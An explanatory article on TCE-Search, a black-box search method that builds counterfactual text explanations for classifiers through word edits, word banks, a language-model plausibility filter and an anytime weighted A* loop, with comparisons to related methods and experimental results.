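# Model-Agnostic Search for Counterfactual Text Explanations

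## What a counterfactual text explanation is

A counterfactual text explanation is a slightly changed copy of a text that a classifier labels differently from the original. A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes, such as positive and negative reviews or spam and legitimate mail. Many classifiers are too complex for anyone to follow from input to output, but the changed copy shows a person what the classifier responds to without showing how it computes. Researchers use such copies to explain single decisions, to find faults and biases, and to produce extra training data.

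A sentiment classifier changes its label for the one-line film review "this beautifully animated epic is never dull" when "entertaining" replaces "dull". The example comes from *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (Gilo and Markovitch, 2024), which presents TCE-Search, a method that finds rewrites by trying out edits. The swap turns praise into complaint, so a classifier that handles "never" properly goes from positive to negative. A crude classifier that only counts pleasant and unpleasant words would go from negative to positive, because a pleasant word has replaced an unpleasant one. The one-word change is therefore informative only when shown with both labels.

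### Where the idea comes from

The idea came to machine learning from a legal debate. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) looked at what explanation a person could get under EU data protection law when an algorithm turns her down. Lenders want to keep their systems secret, and few applicants could make sense of millions of internal variables. The paper proposed explaining the decision by facts about the applicant, for example that she was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000.

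They then made this an optimisation problem. Keep the trained classifier f fixed, write x for the original input and y′ for the output the person wanted, and look for the input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is small when the classifier's output on x′ is near y′. The second is small when x′ is near x, as measured by a distance d. λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. In practice, one solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′.

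A counterfactual explanation is deliberately partial. Wachter and colleagues point out that if a counterfactual changes an applicant's race, the decision depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show whether race mattered. The same is true of words, so the swap in the film review does not show that "beautifully" had no effect.

People explain things to one another in a similar way. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and concluded that someone who asks why P happened usually means why P rather than some Q that they expected. P is the "fact" and Q the "foil". Some philosophers think a why-question asked out of plain curiosity needs no foil, but contrastive questions are easier to answer. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather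 than "spider", it is enough to mention the six legs, without describing the eyes or wings.

For a text classifier, the foil is the label that the text did not get. "Contrastive" and "counterfactual" have different meanings, though *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that writers often conflate them. A contrastive explanation compares two outcomes, while a counterfactual explanation varies the input. In the film review, the contrast is between the two labels, and the changed word is the counterfactual that explains it.

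### The problem in symbols

In the version that Gilo and Markovitch wrote down for text, D is the set of texts in some domain, say film reviews, and C is a finite set of labels. The classifier supplies σ(x, y), a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how probable it is that text x belongs to class y. The label φ(x) is the class with the highest σ. For a text x with label y, the user chooses three things:

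- a target label y′, different from y, which the rewrite should receive;
- a confidence threshold τ, between 0 and 1;
- a distance function d, which gives a number for how far one text is from another.

A text x′ in D is a counterfactual example for x if φ(x′) = y′ and σ(x′, y′) > τ. The task is to find the nearest one:

argmin d(x, x′) over all x′ in D with φ(x′) = y′ and σ(x′, y′) > τ

With two classes, a threshold of τ = 0.5, the value in most of the experiments, has no effect because the winning class already has more than half the probability. With three classes, it can rule texts out. If a text has probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, its winning class falls short of 0.5. Raising τ leaves fewer texts that qualify, so the nearest one is either as close as before or further away.

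A text can be a counterfactual at any distance from the original. For example, any review that the classifier confidently labels negative is a counterfactual for any review it labels positive. The distance d is used only to rank counterfactuals.

The definition is still in use. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, use the same minimisation for language models that explain their own decisions, except that they ask for any label other than the original, which is equivalent when there are only two labels. They also state that they do not prove a rewrite is the closest one in all of natural language. Such a proof is difficult because there are so many possible rewrites. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a 20-word review has about 200,000 one-word replacements and about 19 billion two-word replacements. In practice,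 a method returns the best rewrite it found.

### Why methods for tables fail on text

A loan application is a row of numbers, and the 2017 method adjusts those numbers until the model's output changes. Even with numeric data, the method can produce impossible values. Wachter and colleagues tried it on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, coded as 0 or 1. The optimiser produced students whose race was 0.3, 0.9 or −0.4. Fixing this took only two runs, one with race set to 0 and one with race set to 1, after which they kept the result nearer to the original student.

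Text consists entirely of discrete variables. No word lies three tenths of the way from "dull" to "entertaining". Doing a separate run for each value took two runs for race, but text would need one for every combination of vocabulary words across all positions.

Turning the words into numbers does not help much. Neural classifiers represent each word by an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. An optimiser can change these numbers smoothly, but the result usually matches no word, so nobody can read it. Simpler classifiers have a similar problem. Most of the TCE-Search experiments use a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), which takes a row of word counts as its input. A changed row might contain one fewer "dull" and one more "worst", but it is not a sentence because counts have no order. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural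 Language Counterfactual Generation*, add that a rewritten text has to respect grammar, context and logic.

Methods for text therefore edit the words themselves, mostly with the help of language models. An ordinary language model gives each word in a text a probability based on the words before it. Its loss on the text is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, which is low for text like its training data and high for garbled text. A masked language model takes a sentence with one word hidden and uses the words on both sides to return scored candidates for that word. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the hidden word comes before "moment", and a model meant to produce something negative might return "terrible" or "dismal". TCE-Search uses a masked model to propose words and an ordinary one to discard candidates that read badly.

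### Valid, close and plausible

A good rewrite has to meet three requirements. It is valid if the classifier being explained gives it the target label. It is close if d is small. It is plausible if it reads like a text that could occur in the domain ("x′ in D" in the formula).

A counterfactual must be valid, plausible and close to the original text all at once. Suppose a classifier labels the review "This beautifully animated epic is never dull" positive and the user wants a negative version. Replacing "never dull" with "never boring" changes one word and reads well, but the label very likely stays positive, so the rewrite is not valid. "This beautifully animated epic is refund dull" also changes one word, and it could flip a classifier whose training reviews had "refund" mostly in angry ones, but no reviewer would write it. The negative review "the latest adam sandler assault and possibly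 the worst film of the year", from the data of Gilo and Markovitch, is valid and plausible, but it shares no word with the original review and so explains nothing about it.

The requirements also conflict with one another. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) illustrates this with loan applicants. The smallest change that crosses the classifier's decision boundary can produce a combination of features that no real applicant has, while a slightly larger change produces one that real applicants do have.

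Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured a conflict between validity and closeness. They used sets of inputs small enough to list in full. One dataset held 1,920 combinations of age and education, each written out as a description of a person, and a language model had to say whether that person earned more than $50,000. Because the model labelled every combination, the researchers knew the nearest true counterfactual for each one. The model then had to produce counterfactuals for its own answers. On the three datasets, OpenAI's o3 always flipped its own label, but it overshot the nearest possible answer by 16, 42 and 50 percent of the width of the data. When told to make the smallest change that would work, it flipped the label in only about 40 percent of cases, and in those it overshot by 1 or 2 percent. None of the seven models managed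 both validity and closeness.

Those models date from early 2025 or earlier, and size does help with part of the problem. Kalyvas and colleagues compared ten open models from two families and found that the flip rate (the share of rewrites that change the label) rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Closeness to the original was much more weakly related to size. They could not measure how far each rewrite was from the best one available, because nobody knows the best rewrite of a free text.

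Users may judge closeness differently from a standard proximity measure. In a pilot study with 20 crowd workers, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, found that the counterfactual people preferred was also the closest by a standard measure in only 64 percent of cases. The study was small and dealt with feature values, not texts, but it is a reason to leave the choice of d to the user.

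### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a classifier make a mistake, even though a person would see the right answer as unchanged. It is mathematically almost identical to a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues remarked that the smallest change to an image that alters its label is essentially a counterfactual. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call the two formally equivalent and say they differ in meaning.

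Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, thinks there are formal differences too. An adversarial example is misclassified by definition, but a counterfactual may be classified correctly. A counterfactual should also be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example need only be close enough to serve its purpose. He imagines a loan applicant who learns that she would get the loan with €5,000 more in salary and one fewer outstanding loan, which is a counterfactual. If she instead gets the loan by falsely declaring that she owns two pets, with no change in her actual circumstances, she has found an adversarial example.

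An edited text is adversarial if it flips the classifier's label but a human reader would keep the original one. "Never entertaining" deserves a different label from "never dull", so it is not adversarial. If "never boring" flipped the classifier, it would be adversarial and also a counterfactual, since the formula does not mention the true label. A developer should probably look at such cases first, because a flip without a change of meaning is a fault in the classifier. Some cases are hard to place. TCE-Search changed the label of "ohio holdings corp." from business to sports by replacing "corp." with "team", and it is doubtful whether a person would file "ohio holdings team" under sports.

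Gilo and Markovitch seem to go a little too far when they say that adversarial algorithms cannot be used for explanation because nothing requires them to produce plausible text. One such algorithm, HotFlip, was a poor explainer but not a useless one in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024), which tested it on 1,000 sentences from film reviews. It flipped the label of 63 percent of them and stayed closer to the originals than any of the four other methods, but its sentences were the least natural of the five, as measured by a language model.

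### What "model-agnostic" and "without retraining" promise

HotFlip needs white-box access, meaning access to the classifier's internals. It uses the gradients, which measure how the output would change if each input number changed slightly. A method with black-box access uses only the classifier's outputs. Only black-box methods are model-agnostic, meaning they work on any classifier. Random forests have no gradients, and companies that sell access to a classifier rarely share its internals.

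However, TCE-Search needs black-box access to the probabilities σ, not just the label. It uses them to check the threshold and to judge which unfinished rewrites are getting closer to it, so it can't explain a service that returns only "positive" or "negative".

Searching without gradients makes labels harder to flip, though it is hard to say by how much. On one of McAleese and Keane's tasks, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, the white-box method CLOSS flipped 99 percent of the labels, while the better of two prompts to GPT-4 Turbo, a black-box approach, flipped 42 percent. This gap overstates the benefit of gradients, because GPT-4 Turbo did not test its rewrites on the classifier, whereas a black-box search does and keeps going when they fail.

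TCE-Search lets a user change the distance d or the classifier without retraining. Suppose an analyst at a video game shop wants to know why a random forest marks certain customer reviews as negative. She first asks for rewrites that change as few words as possible, so d counts word edits. Her manager then complains that some rewrites no longer make the same point, and wants them to stay near the original in meaning. With TCE-Search, she switches to a d that compares numerical representations of the two texts and runs the search again. If she were using an editor that learned during training what a close rewrite is, she might have to retrain it. If the engineers later replace the random forest with a support vector machine (another standard kind of classifier), she runs the search on the new model.

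The search will run on the new classifier, but it may not work as well. When Gilo and Markovitch tried three classifiers on Yelp business reviews, the average rewrite took 0.43 word edits per word of the original for the random forest, 0.53 for logistic regression and 0.62 for the support vector machine.

Before the first search, TCE-Search fine-tunes one ordinary language model for the whole dataset and one masked model for each class, which means training existing models a little further on texts from the domain. The analyst can then change the distance, the threshold, the time limit or the classifier without retraining these models. If she moves to a new domain, such as from game reviews to news headlines, she has to fine-tune them again.

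## How candidate rewrites are produced

TCE-Search builds a rewrite one word at a time. It starts from the original text and applies edit operators, which are rules that take a text and return candidate texts, each made by a single-word change. It then picks one candidate to change further. Every candidate is a whole text that a person can read and a classifier can label, so the method never has to convert a numerical representation back into text.

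The idea comes from the same laboratory at the Technion in Israel. In *Textual Membership Queries*, Zarecki and Markovitch (2018) generated new sentences for people to label, so that a classifier could learn from few examples. Their operators replaced a noun, verb or adjective with one of the ten words with the closest embeddings, provided the sentence kept its grammatical structure. Words used in similar contexts have similar embeddings, even opposites such as "good" and "bad", so such a swap may or may not move a text towards a particular class. Because a counterfactual search needs to move the text towards one class, most of TCE-Search's operators take their words from that class.

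### Filling a blank

Mask filling blanks out one word of the text and runs a masked language model on the rest. TCE-Search uses DistilBERT, a small model of this kind, and fine-tunes a separate copy for each class, using only training texts of that class. To make a positive review negative, it uses the copy trained on negative reviews. The model returns scored words for the blank, and mask filling keeps every word that scores at least half as much as the best one. If the scores are 0.30, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.10, it keeps the first three words. It then repeats this for every other word in the text.

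This cutoff keeps more suggestions when many words would fit the context than when only one makes sense. *TIGTEC* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2023), a similar method, always uses the 50 most likely words for each blank.

There is fairly good evidence that the filling model should be given the target class. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasovic and Peters (2020) trained a model to fill blanked-out stretches of film reviews. The edits amounted to 17 percent of a review's words when the model received the class label in both fine-tuning and editing, compared with 37 percent when it received no label at either stage. A model with no fine-tuning did about the same as the one without labels (36 percent). In every case, the edits flipped at least 99 percent of the labels.

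Bhan and colleagues also gained little from fine-tuning on the domain without separating the classes. Their success rate rose from 94.6 to 94.8 percent, and the similarity between rewrite and original rose from 93.3 to 94.4 percent. TCE-Search conveys the class through separate models rather than a label, so these results support its design only by analogy.

A weakness of mask filling is that the model does not see the word it is replacing. In *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation*, Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) point out that once a name is masked, the model is unlikely to guess it again. In *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer with Padded Masked Language Models*, Malmi, Severyn and Rothe (2020) found that a model trained on the target domain can assign high confidence to replacing a rare name with a common one, which does not help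 change the style. They added a check by a model of the source domain. Without it, the share of exactly correct answers on a sentence-joining task fell from 12.65 to 2.14 percent.

TCE-Search has no such check. Given "best punjabi food i've had in the north american continent", it may well try "best thai food". This swap does not help, but the search can rule it out only after running the classifier on it.

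A blank also holds only one entry from the model's vocabulary, and that vocabulary stores many longer words in pieces. If it stores "overpriced" as "over" and "priced", the model cannot fill a single blank with "overpriced".

### Inserting and deleting words

Insertion uses the same masked model but puts the blank between two neighbouring words, so the candidate is one word longer. One rewrite in Gilo and Markovitch's data turns the positive "like halo? then you'll like halo 4" into the negative "then you'll not like halo 4", a change that only insertion can make in one step. Blanks go only between words, so insertion cannot add a word at the beginning or end.

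Deletion makes candidates without a model, by copying the text with one word removed each time. Deleting "never" from "this beautifully animated epic is never dull" gives "this beautifully animated epic is dull", which turns praise into a complaint. One round of edits on this seven-word review involves seven blanks for replacement, six for insertion and seven deletions, not counting any word-bank swaps.

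*Anytime Generation of Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification* (Gilo and Markovitch, 2022) described the method under its earlier name, ACE-TXT, with operators that only replaced words. Insertion and deletion were added later.

### Word banks

A word bank is a list of ten words that are typical of a class and share a part of speech, for example ten adjectives typical of negative reviews. TCE-Search builds the banks from the training texts before any search starts. The operator then replaces a word in the text with each of the ten words, in turn, from the target class's bank for the same part of speech. Matching the part of speech keeps most results grammatical.

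To fill a bank, TCE-Search runs a multinomial test on each word of the right part of speech. The test measures how likely the word's distribution over the classes would be if the word were unrelated to them. With two classes, it is the binomial test, which can be used to check whether a coin is fair. Suppose half of the training texts are positive and an adjective occurs in 20 texts. By chance, 15 or more of the 20 would be positive about 2 percent of the time, so an adjective with 15 positive texts counts as over-represented at the cutoff of p < 0.05. An adjective with 14 does not, because the probability is nearly 6 percent. Of the words that pass, TCE-Search keeps the ten with the lowest p.

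Choosing words by lowest p-value favours common ones. An adjective found in 1,000 texts, 600 of them positive, has a p-value below one in a billion. An adjective found in 20 texts, all of them positive, has a p-value of about one in a million, so it ranks lower even though it is a stronger sign of a positive text. Favouring common words is probably an advantage with the random forest used in most of the experiments. That classifier counts only 1,500 words, so replacing a word with one outside that list has the same effect as deleting it, and common words are likely to be on the list.

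Trying ten replacements for every word in a text would take a lot of computation, and some parts of speech have little to do with the classes. Which ones matter depends on the task: adjectives separate praise from complaint, for example, and nouns separate business news from sport. TCE-Search decides which parts of speech to swap using a second test, MANOVA (multivariate analysis of variance), which checks whether the averages of several numbers, taken together, differ between groups. For each part of speech, TCE-Search lists the words that occur in each class and converts them to embeddings. It swaps words of that part of speech only if the average embedding differs between the classes with p below 0.05.

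Gilo and Markovitch acknowledge that some of MANOVA's assumptions may be violated, but they don't say which. The test assumes, among other things, that the observations are independent and that each group follows a normal distribution with the same spread. Independence looks doubtful here, because a word like "good" appears in both positive and negative reviews and so belongs to both groups. Violations do limited damage because the test only decides which swaps to try. If it wrongly includes a part of speech, the search wastes time on unhelpful swaps, and if it wrongly excludes one, the search misses some useful swaps. Neither mistake can make a rewrite invalid, because the classifier still has to give it the target label.

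Word banks supply words associated with the target class, but don't account for the surrounding sentence. If a tagger marks "north" as an adjective, the bank for negative reviews might turn "the north american continent" into "the terrible american continent". A masked model uses the surrounding sentence to choose a word, but this can make it harder to change the label because the surrounding words still belong to the original class. TCE-Search changed the label of the sports headline "illinois apparently is going to spend a little longer at no. 1 this time" to business by replacing "illinois" with "company". The new word fits the business topic better than it fits the sentence, so it probably came from a bank.

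### Antonyms

The last operator looks a word up in WordNet, a dictionary database, and returns one candidate for each antonym listed there. It is optional and intended for sentiment, where opposites matter. A news story's label doesn't depend on opposites, and a word like "hockey" has none. Wang and colleagues list antonym lookup as a common way to make counterfactuals, along with inserting "not" and swapping subject and object. Like the banks, the lookup ignores context, so for "good" it returns both "bad" and "evil". Users can also add their own operators, such as one that exchanges drug names in medical notes.

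### The plausibility filter

Some of these candidates will inevitably be nonsense, so TCE-Search filters them with a GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on texts from the domain. It keeps a candidate only if the model's loss on it is at most 1.5 times the loss on the original. Ross and colleagues had used a similar loss ratio to report how natural their finished edits were, whereas TCE-Search applies the limit during the search, to every intermediate text as well as the final one. The user can lower the limit to make the filter stricter.

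Checking every step keeps the search out of garbled text, which would give the masked model little useful context. It also blocks some good rewrites. If a rewrite needs two changes and the text reads badly with only one of them, the filter may reject the intermediate text, and the search never reaches the good one. Forristal and colleagues give an example from a different task, rewriting modern English in the style of Shakespeare. To get from "How are you?" to "How art thou?" one word at a time, a program has to pass through "How art you?", which it will probably reject.

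Reviews have the same problem with "a" and "an". Suppose the search is trying to turn "an excellent meal" into "a terrible meal". If the original has a loss of 4 per word, its total is 12, and the filter allows a three-word candidate up to 18. Changing only the adjective gives "an terrible meal". If this mistake makes the text a thousand times less probable, it adds 6.9 to the total, and the filter discards the candidate at 18.9. Changing only the article gives "a excellent meal", which probably fails too. "A terrible meal" would pass easily, but the search probably can't reach it by replacing one word at a time. Unlike with "How art thou?", there is an easy workaround. The search can delete "an" and then replace the adjective, which gives "terrible meal", also two word edits from the original.

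In a long text, the mistake barely changes the loss ratio. A 30-word review with the same loss per word has a total loss of 120 and a limit of 180. Changing "an excellent" to "an terrible" raises the total to 126.9, a ratio of 1.06, so the filter accepts it. If that change alone flips the label and d counts word edits, the search will rank the ungrammatical version above the corrected one, because correcting the article takes a second edit. The limit of 1.5 is therefore strict for very short texts and lenient for long ones. Whether a loss ratio measures plausibility well is a separate question.

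Other methods avoid the halfway problem by changing more than one word at a time. Malmi and colleagues blank out up to four word pieces at once and let the model leave some of the blanks empty. When they tried eight, the results were less grammatical because the model fills each blank independently. Forristal and colleagues prompt a large language model to rewrite the whole sentence at each step. In a test with 13-token sentences, ten of these steps came closer to the desired distribution of texts than 130 single-word steps.

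Recent methods for counterfactuals also tend to use larger steps. *iFlip* (2026) prompts a language model for a complete rewrite, then prompts it again with the classifier's new label and confidence. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), which explains classifiers that take both images and text, is closer to TCE-Search in that a separately trained masked model proposes new lines or sentences and the classifier's scores guide the choice among them. Larger steps risk changing more of the text than necessary, which single-word edits largely avoid.

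### What each operator contributes

Gilo and Markovitch measured how much two operators help by removing them one at a time. They explained a random forest's decisions on 200 texts from each of eight datasets, with a budget of 2,000 language model calls per text, not counting calls whose results were already in memory. The numbers are average word edits per word of the original, so lower is better.

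| Dataset | All operators | Without word banks | Without antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.088 | 0.135 | 0.086 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.426 | 0.510 | 0.437 |
| Amazon (video game reviews) | 0.398 | 0.470 | 0.411 |
| Airline (tweets about airlines) | 0.153 | 0.200 | 0.154 |
| Genre (film plots, drama or comedy) | 0.269 | 0.464 | 0.290 |
| AGNews (business or sports news) | 0.234 | 0.343 | 0.237 |
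| Science (Reddit comments, physics or biology) | 0.305 | 0.442 | 0.311 |
| Spam (text messages) | 0.261 | 0.362 | 0.254 |

Removing the word banks raised the distance on all eight datasets, by 18 percent (Amazon) to 72 percent (Genre), and every increase was statistically significant. On SST, the search changed about one word in seven without the word banks, compared with one in eleven with them. Removing the antonyms made no significant difference on any dataset, including the four sentiment datasets for which Gilo and Markovitch had added them.

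Antonyms are probably redundant once the search has word banks, but without the banks they help, even on film plots. In the 2022 experiments, which also gave the search 2,000 calls but had no insertion or deletion, mask filling alone scored 0.574 on Genre, where lower is better. Adding antonyms reduced this to 0.451, adding word banks instead reduced it to 0.196, and adding both reduced it to 0.189. With very small budgets, word banks can make results worse because they increase the number of candidates.

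The benefit of the banks is hard to generalize to other settings. The ablation used a random forest that counts words, which class-typical words can easily sway, and did not include a neural classifier, which takes context into account. The averages also include texts for which the search found nothing closer than the nearest training text of the target class. These fallbacks can be very far from the original, so part of the gain may come from fewer failures rather than smaller edits. The ablation kept insertion, deletion and the part-of-speech test in place throughout, so it does not show how much they contribute.

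### What needs training, and when

Before its first search, TCE-Search requires fine-tuning three models for two classes or four models for three classes, because each class has its own masked model. Fine-tuning takes three passes through each model's training texts. The word banks require counting and testing but no training.

The models learn from the texts and their labels, not from the classifier's internals, so they do not depend on the classifier as long as the labels stay the same. They also do not depend on the distance, the threshold or the compute budget. Ross and colleagues instead use the classifier's gradients to choose which words to blank out while training their editing model, which ties that model to one classifier.

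A new set of labels for the same texts requires less fine-tuning than a new domain. If the analyst at the video game shop starts sorting her reviews by topic instead of sentiment, she needs new masked models and new banks, but she can keep the language model because it was fine-tuned without labels. If she adds a third class, she needs one more masked model and has to recompute the banks of the old classes too, because whether a word is over-represented in one class depends on the other classes.

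The preparation also requires labelled texts, which someone examining another person's classifier may not have. They could label their own texts with the classifier instead. Ross and colleagues tried this with their editing model and got similar results. On film reviews, the edits came to 17.3 percent of the words with the classifier's labels and 18.5 percent with the true ones, and every label flipped in both cases. On multiple-choice questions about a text, 91.5 percent of the answers flipped with the classifier's labels and 94.5 percent with the true ones. For TCE-Search, this shortcut would make the masked models depend on the classifier. If the classifier changed, the labels would change too, and the user would have to decide whether they differed enough to justify fine-tuning again.

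## How the search decides which text to extend

Even after filtering, the operators produce far more readable candidates than TCE-Search has time to extend, because each candidate has about as many successors as the original text. Gilo and Markovitch treat choosing among them as a search problem, like planning a route or solving a sliding-tile puzzle.

The states of this problem are the texts of the domain, and the starting state is the original text x. A text t passes the goal test if it is a counterfactual for the target label y′ at the threshold τ. The cost of a text is its distance from the original:

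g(t) = d(x, t)

In TCE-Search, a text's cost depends only on the text itself and not on the edits that produced it, whereas in route planning costs add up along the road. If the search replaces "good" with "nice" and then "nice" with "bad", it has taken two steps, but the result is still one word edit away from the original.

Cost alone would be a poor guide, because it is lowest for texts that have hardly changed, whether or not they are any nearer to the target class. The search also needs a heuristic, an estimate of how far a state still is from the goal. TCE-Search computes one from the classifier's confidence:

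h(t) = max(0, (τ − σ(t, y′)) / τ)

A text with a target probability of 0 has h = 1. As the probability rises, h falls, and it reaches 0 at the threshold τ. With τ = 0.5, a text with a target probability of 0.30 has h = 0.4. With τ = 0.9, the same text has h = 0.67 because its probability is further below the threshold.

The score of a text combines the two numbers, and the text with the lowest score is the next one to extend:

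f(t) = (1 − w) · g(t) + w · h(t)

The heuristic weight w ranges from 0 to 1. When choosing which text to extend, the search ignores distance at w = 1 and the classifier's confidence at w = 0.

A run of the search starts with a list that holds only the original text. TCE-Search takes the text with the lowest score off the list, applies the operators and the filter to it, scores the candidates that survive and adds them to the list. In weighted A*, the algorithm that TCE-Search adapts, the run ends when the text it takes off the list passes the goal test. Candidates stay on the list until their turn comes, so the search can go back to one that it passed over many steps earlier. (A beam search, by contrast, throws away all but the best few candidates at every step.)

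### A worked example

In this invented example, the original is a ten-word review, the threshold is 0.5, and d is the number of word edits divided by the number of words in the original. The list holds two candidates. Candidate A changes one word and has a target probability of 0.30, so g = 0.1 and h = 0.4. Candidate B changes three words and has a target probability of 0.45, so g = 0.3 and h = 0.1.

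| Weight w | Score of A | Score of B | Extended first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.100 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.200 | B |
| 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.250 | A |

The order switches at w = 0.4, where both candidates score 0.22.

The switch happens because a drop of 1 in h can offset w / (1 − w) of extra distance. At w = 0.5 this ratio is 1. Changing one more word in this review adds 0.1 to the distance, so the change must lower h by 0.1 to offset that, which takes a gain of 5 percentage points in target probability. At w = 0.25 the ratio is 1/3, so the same change needs a gain of 15 points. Candidate B changes two more words than A and has a target probability 15 points higher, a gain of 7.5 points per word, which is enough at w = 0.5 but not at w = 0.25.

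### The outer loop

With a high weight, the search finds a counterfactual quickly but makes many edits. Lowering the weight reduces the number of edits, but the search may then run out of time before it finds a counterfactual. TCE-Search therefore runs the search repeatedly, lowering the weight each time.

Before the first run, TCE-Search finds the training text nearest to the original that the classifier assigns to the target class with enough confidence. This text is the default counterfactual and the initial best answer. TCE-Search then runs the search with w = 1. If the result is closer to the original than the best answer so far, it becomes the new best answer. TCE-Search then halves w and searches again from the original text, continuing with 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on until the user stops it or time runs out.

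The run at w = 1 can change more words than necessary, because every counterfactual on the list has a score of 0 at that weight, whether it has two changed words or six. Later runs correct this.

Each run starts from scratch, but TCE-Search stores the outputs of its language models and reuses them. New calls to these models take up more than 95 percent of the running time, so a later run passes quickly through texts that an earlier run covered.

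### Where the method comes from

Pohl (1970), in *Heuristic Search Viewed as Path Finding in a Graph*, used the same weighted sum to look for a path from one point to another, with g as the number of steps taken and h as an estimate of the steps remaining. With w = 0, his algorithm explores the points nearest the start first. With w = 0.5, it is similar to A*, published by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael in 1968, which became the standard method for finding shortest paths. With w = 1, it follows only the heuristic, as an earlier program called the Graph Traverser did. Pohl reported that on the 15-puzzle (a frame of sliding numbered tiles), a higher w gave longer solutions and a narrower search.

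The idea of stopping at any moment came later, from planning under time pressure. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, introduced the name "anytime algorithms" for procedures that can be interrupted at any point and return a result whose value depends on how long they ran. Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, surveyed how to control systems built from several such procedures when finding the best answer is infeasible or takes more computation than it is worth, as in counterfactual search on text.

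*Anytime Heuristic Search* (Hansen and Zhou, 2011) combined the two ideas, as Hansen had first done with Zilberstein and Danilchenko in 1997. Hansen and Zhou observed that a weighted search usually finds its first solution long before the best one, so there is no reason to stop at the first. They also noted that an anytime algorithm may initially have no solution to return. In TCE-Search, the default counterfactual shortens this initial period to the time it takes to go through the training texts.

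TCE-Search's loop is even more similar to that of a planning program built for a 2008 competition, which gave each entrant 30 minutes per problem. In *The Joy of Forgetting*, Richter, Thayer and Ruml (2009) describe how the program began with a purely greedy search and then ran weighted A* with decreasing weights. To their surprise, a series of independent runs seemed to do better than one continued search. Richter, Thayer and Ruml (2010) then showed that early mistakes in a greedy search can make it perform badly afterwards, so they restarted from the initial state. Early mistakes could also hurt the search over reviews. If the run at w = 1 begins by changing an unhelpful word, the list fills up with texts that build on that change. A continued search would have to work through them, whereas a fresh run starts with an empty list.

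The evidence for lowering the weight is mixed. Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun found that it helped robots plan paths. Hansen and Zhou tried it on eight standard planning problems, lowering the weight a little after each solution, and saw no gain over a fixed weight. But the scale of the heuristic in TCE-Search is a further reason to lower the weight there.

### How close the answer is to the best one

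A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the remaining cost. With an admissible heuristic, A* always returns a lowest-cost solution. A* corresponds to w = 0.5 in TCE-Search's notation, so with such a heuristic there would be no reason to try lower weights.

TCE-Search's heuristic, h, is not admissible because it can overestimate the remaining distance. It measures missing probability, while g measures distance, and the two scales are not linked. In the worked example, candidate A has h = 0.4, but if changing one more word flips the label, the true remaining distance is only 0.1. The standard guarantee therefore does not apply to any of the runs, whatever the weight.

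A weaker guarantee does hold. In *Generalized Best-First Search Strategies and the Optimality of A\** (1985), Dechter and Pearl analysed searches that always extend the state with the lowest score, for almost any way of scoring. Each route from the start to a solution has a highest score, and the search never extends a state that scores above the smallest of these. This limits the cost of the solution it returns.

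For TCE-Search the limit works out as follows. A counterfactual has h = 0 (with two classes or a threshold of at least 0.5), so its score is (1 − w) times its distance. Any other text has h of at most 1, so its score is at most (1 − w) times its distance, plus w. Call the greatest distance from the original that a route reaches the peak of that route, and let P be the lowest peak among all routes that end in a counterfactual. If a run finishes, the rewrite x′ that it returns satisfies

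d(x, x′) ≤ P + w / (1 − w)

At w = 0.5 the last term is 1, which for word edits means one edit for every word of the text, so the limit is useless. The term falls to 0.33 at w = 0.25 and to 0.07 at w = 1/16, and it approaches 0 as w does. A run with a very small w therefore returns a rewrite no farther away than P.

That rewrite is also the nearest one if distance is measured in word edits and the direct route is open. A rewrite three edits from the original can be reached through texts one and two edits away, so the farthest text on the route is the rewrite itself, and P is the distance of the nearest counterfactual. In a ten-word review, distances go up in steps of 0.1. At w = 1/16, in the fifth run, the possible excess of 0.07 is smaller than one step, so the run returns a nearest counterfactual. A 200-word review needs a weight below 1/201, which the loop reaches in its ninth run.

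"Nearest" here covers only the texts that the operators and the filter allow the search to build.

The guarantee also requires the run to finish, which takes many model calls for word edits when w is small. At w = 1/16, TCE-Search has to extend every text with one changed word before it accepts a counterfactual with two. If each text has 90 candidates, extending all 90 one-word changes would produce around 4,000 different texts. Each of these needs a call to the filter's language model, and the standard budget in the experiments was 2,000 calls. The guarantee is therefore useful in practice for very small edits in short texts and mostly theoretical beyond that.

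When distance is measured between embeddings, the search can reach a farther counterfactual before the nearest one and stop there. Suppose the original review is "the food was good" and a classifier that counts words labels "the food was not bad" negative. If the distance reflects meaning, this rewrite is very close to the original. But the short sequences of edits that produce it pass through "the food was bad" or "the food was not good", which are farther from the original because they mean the opposite. The classifier labels these negative too, so the search accepts one of them and stops. Distances between grammatical trees can have the same effect, because a half-edited sentence may have a very different structure from both the original and the finished rewrite.

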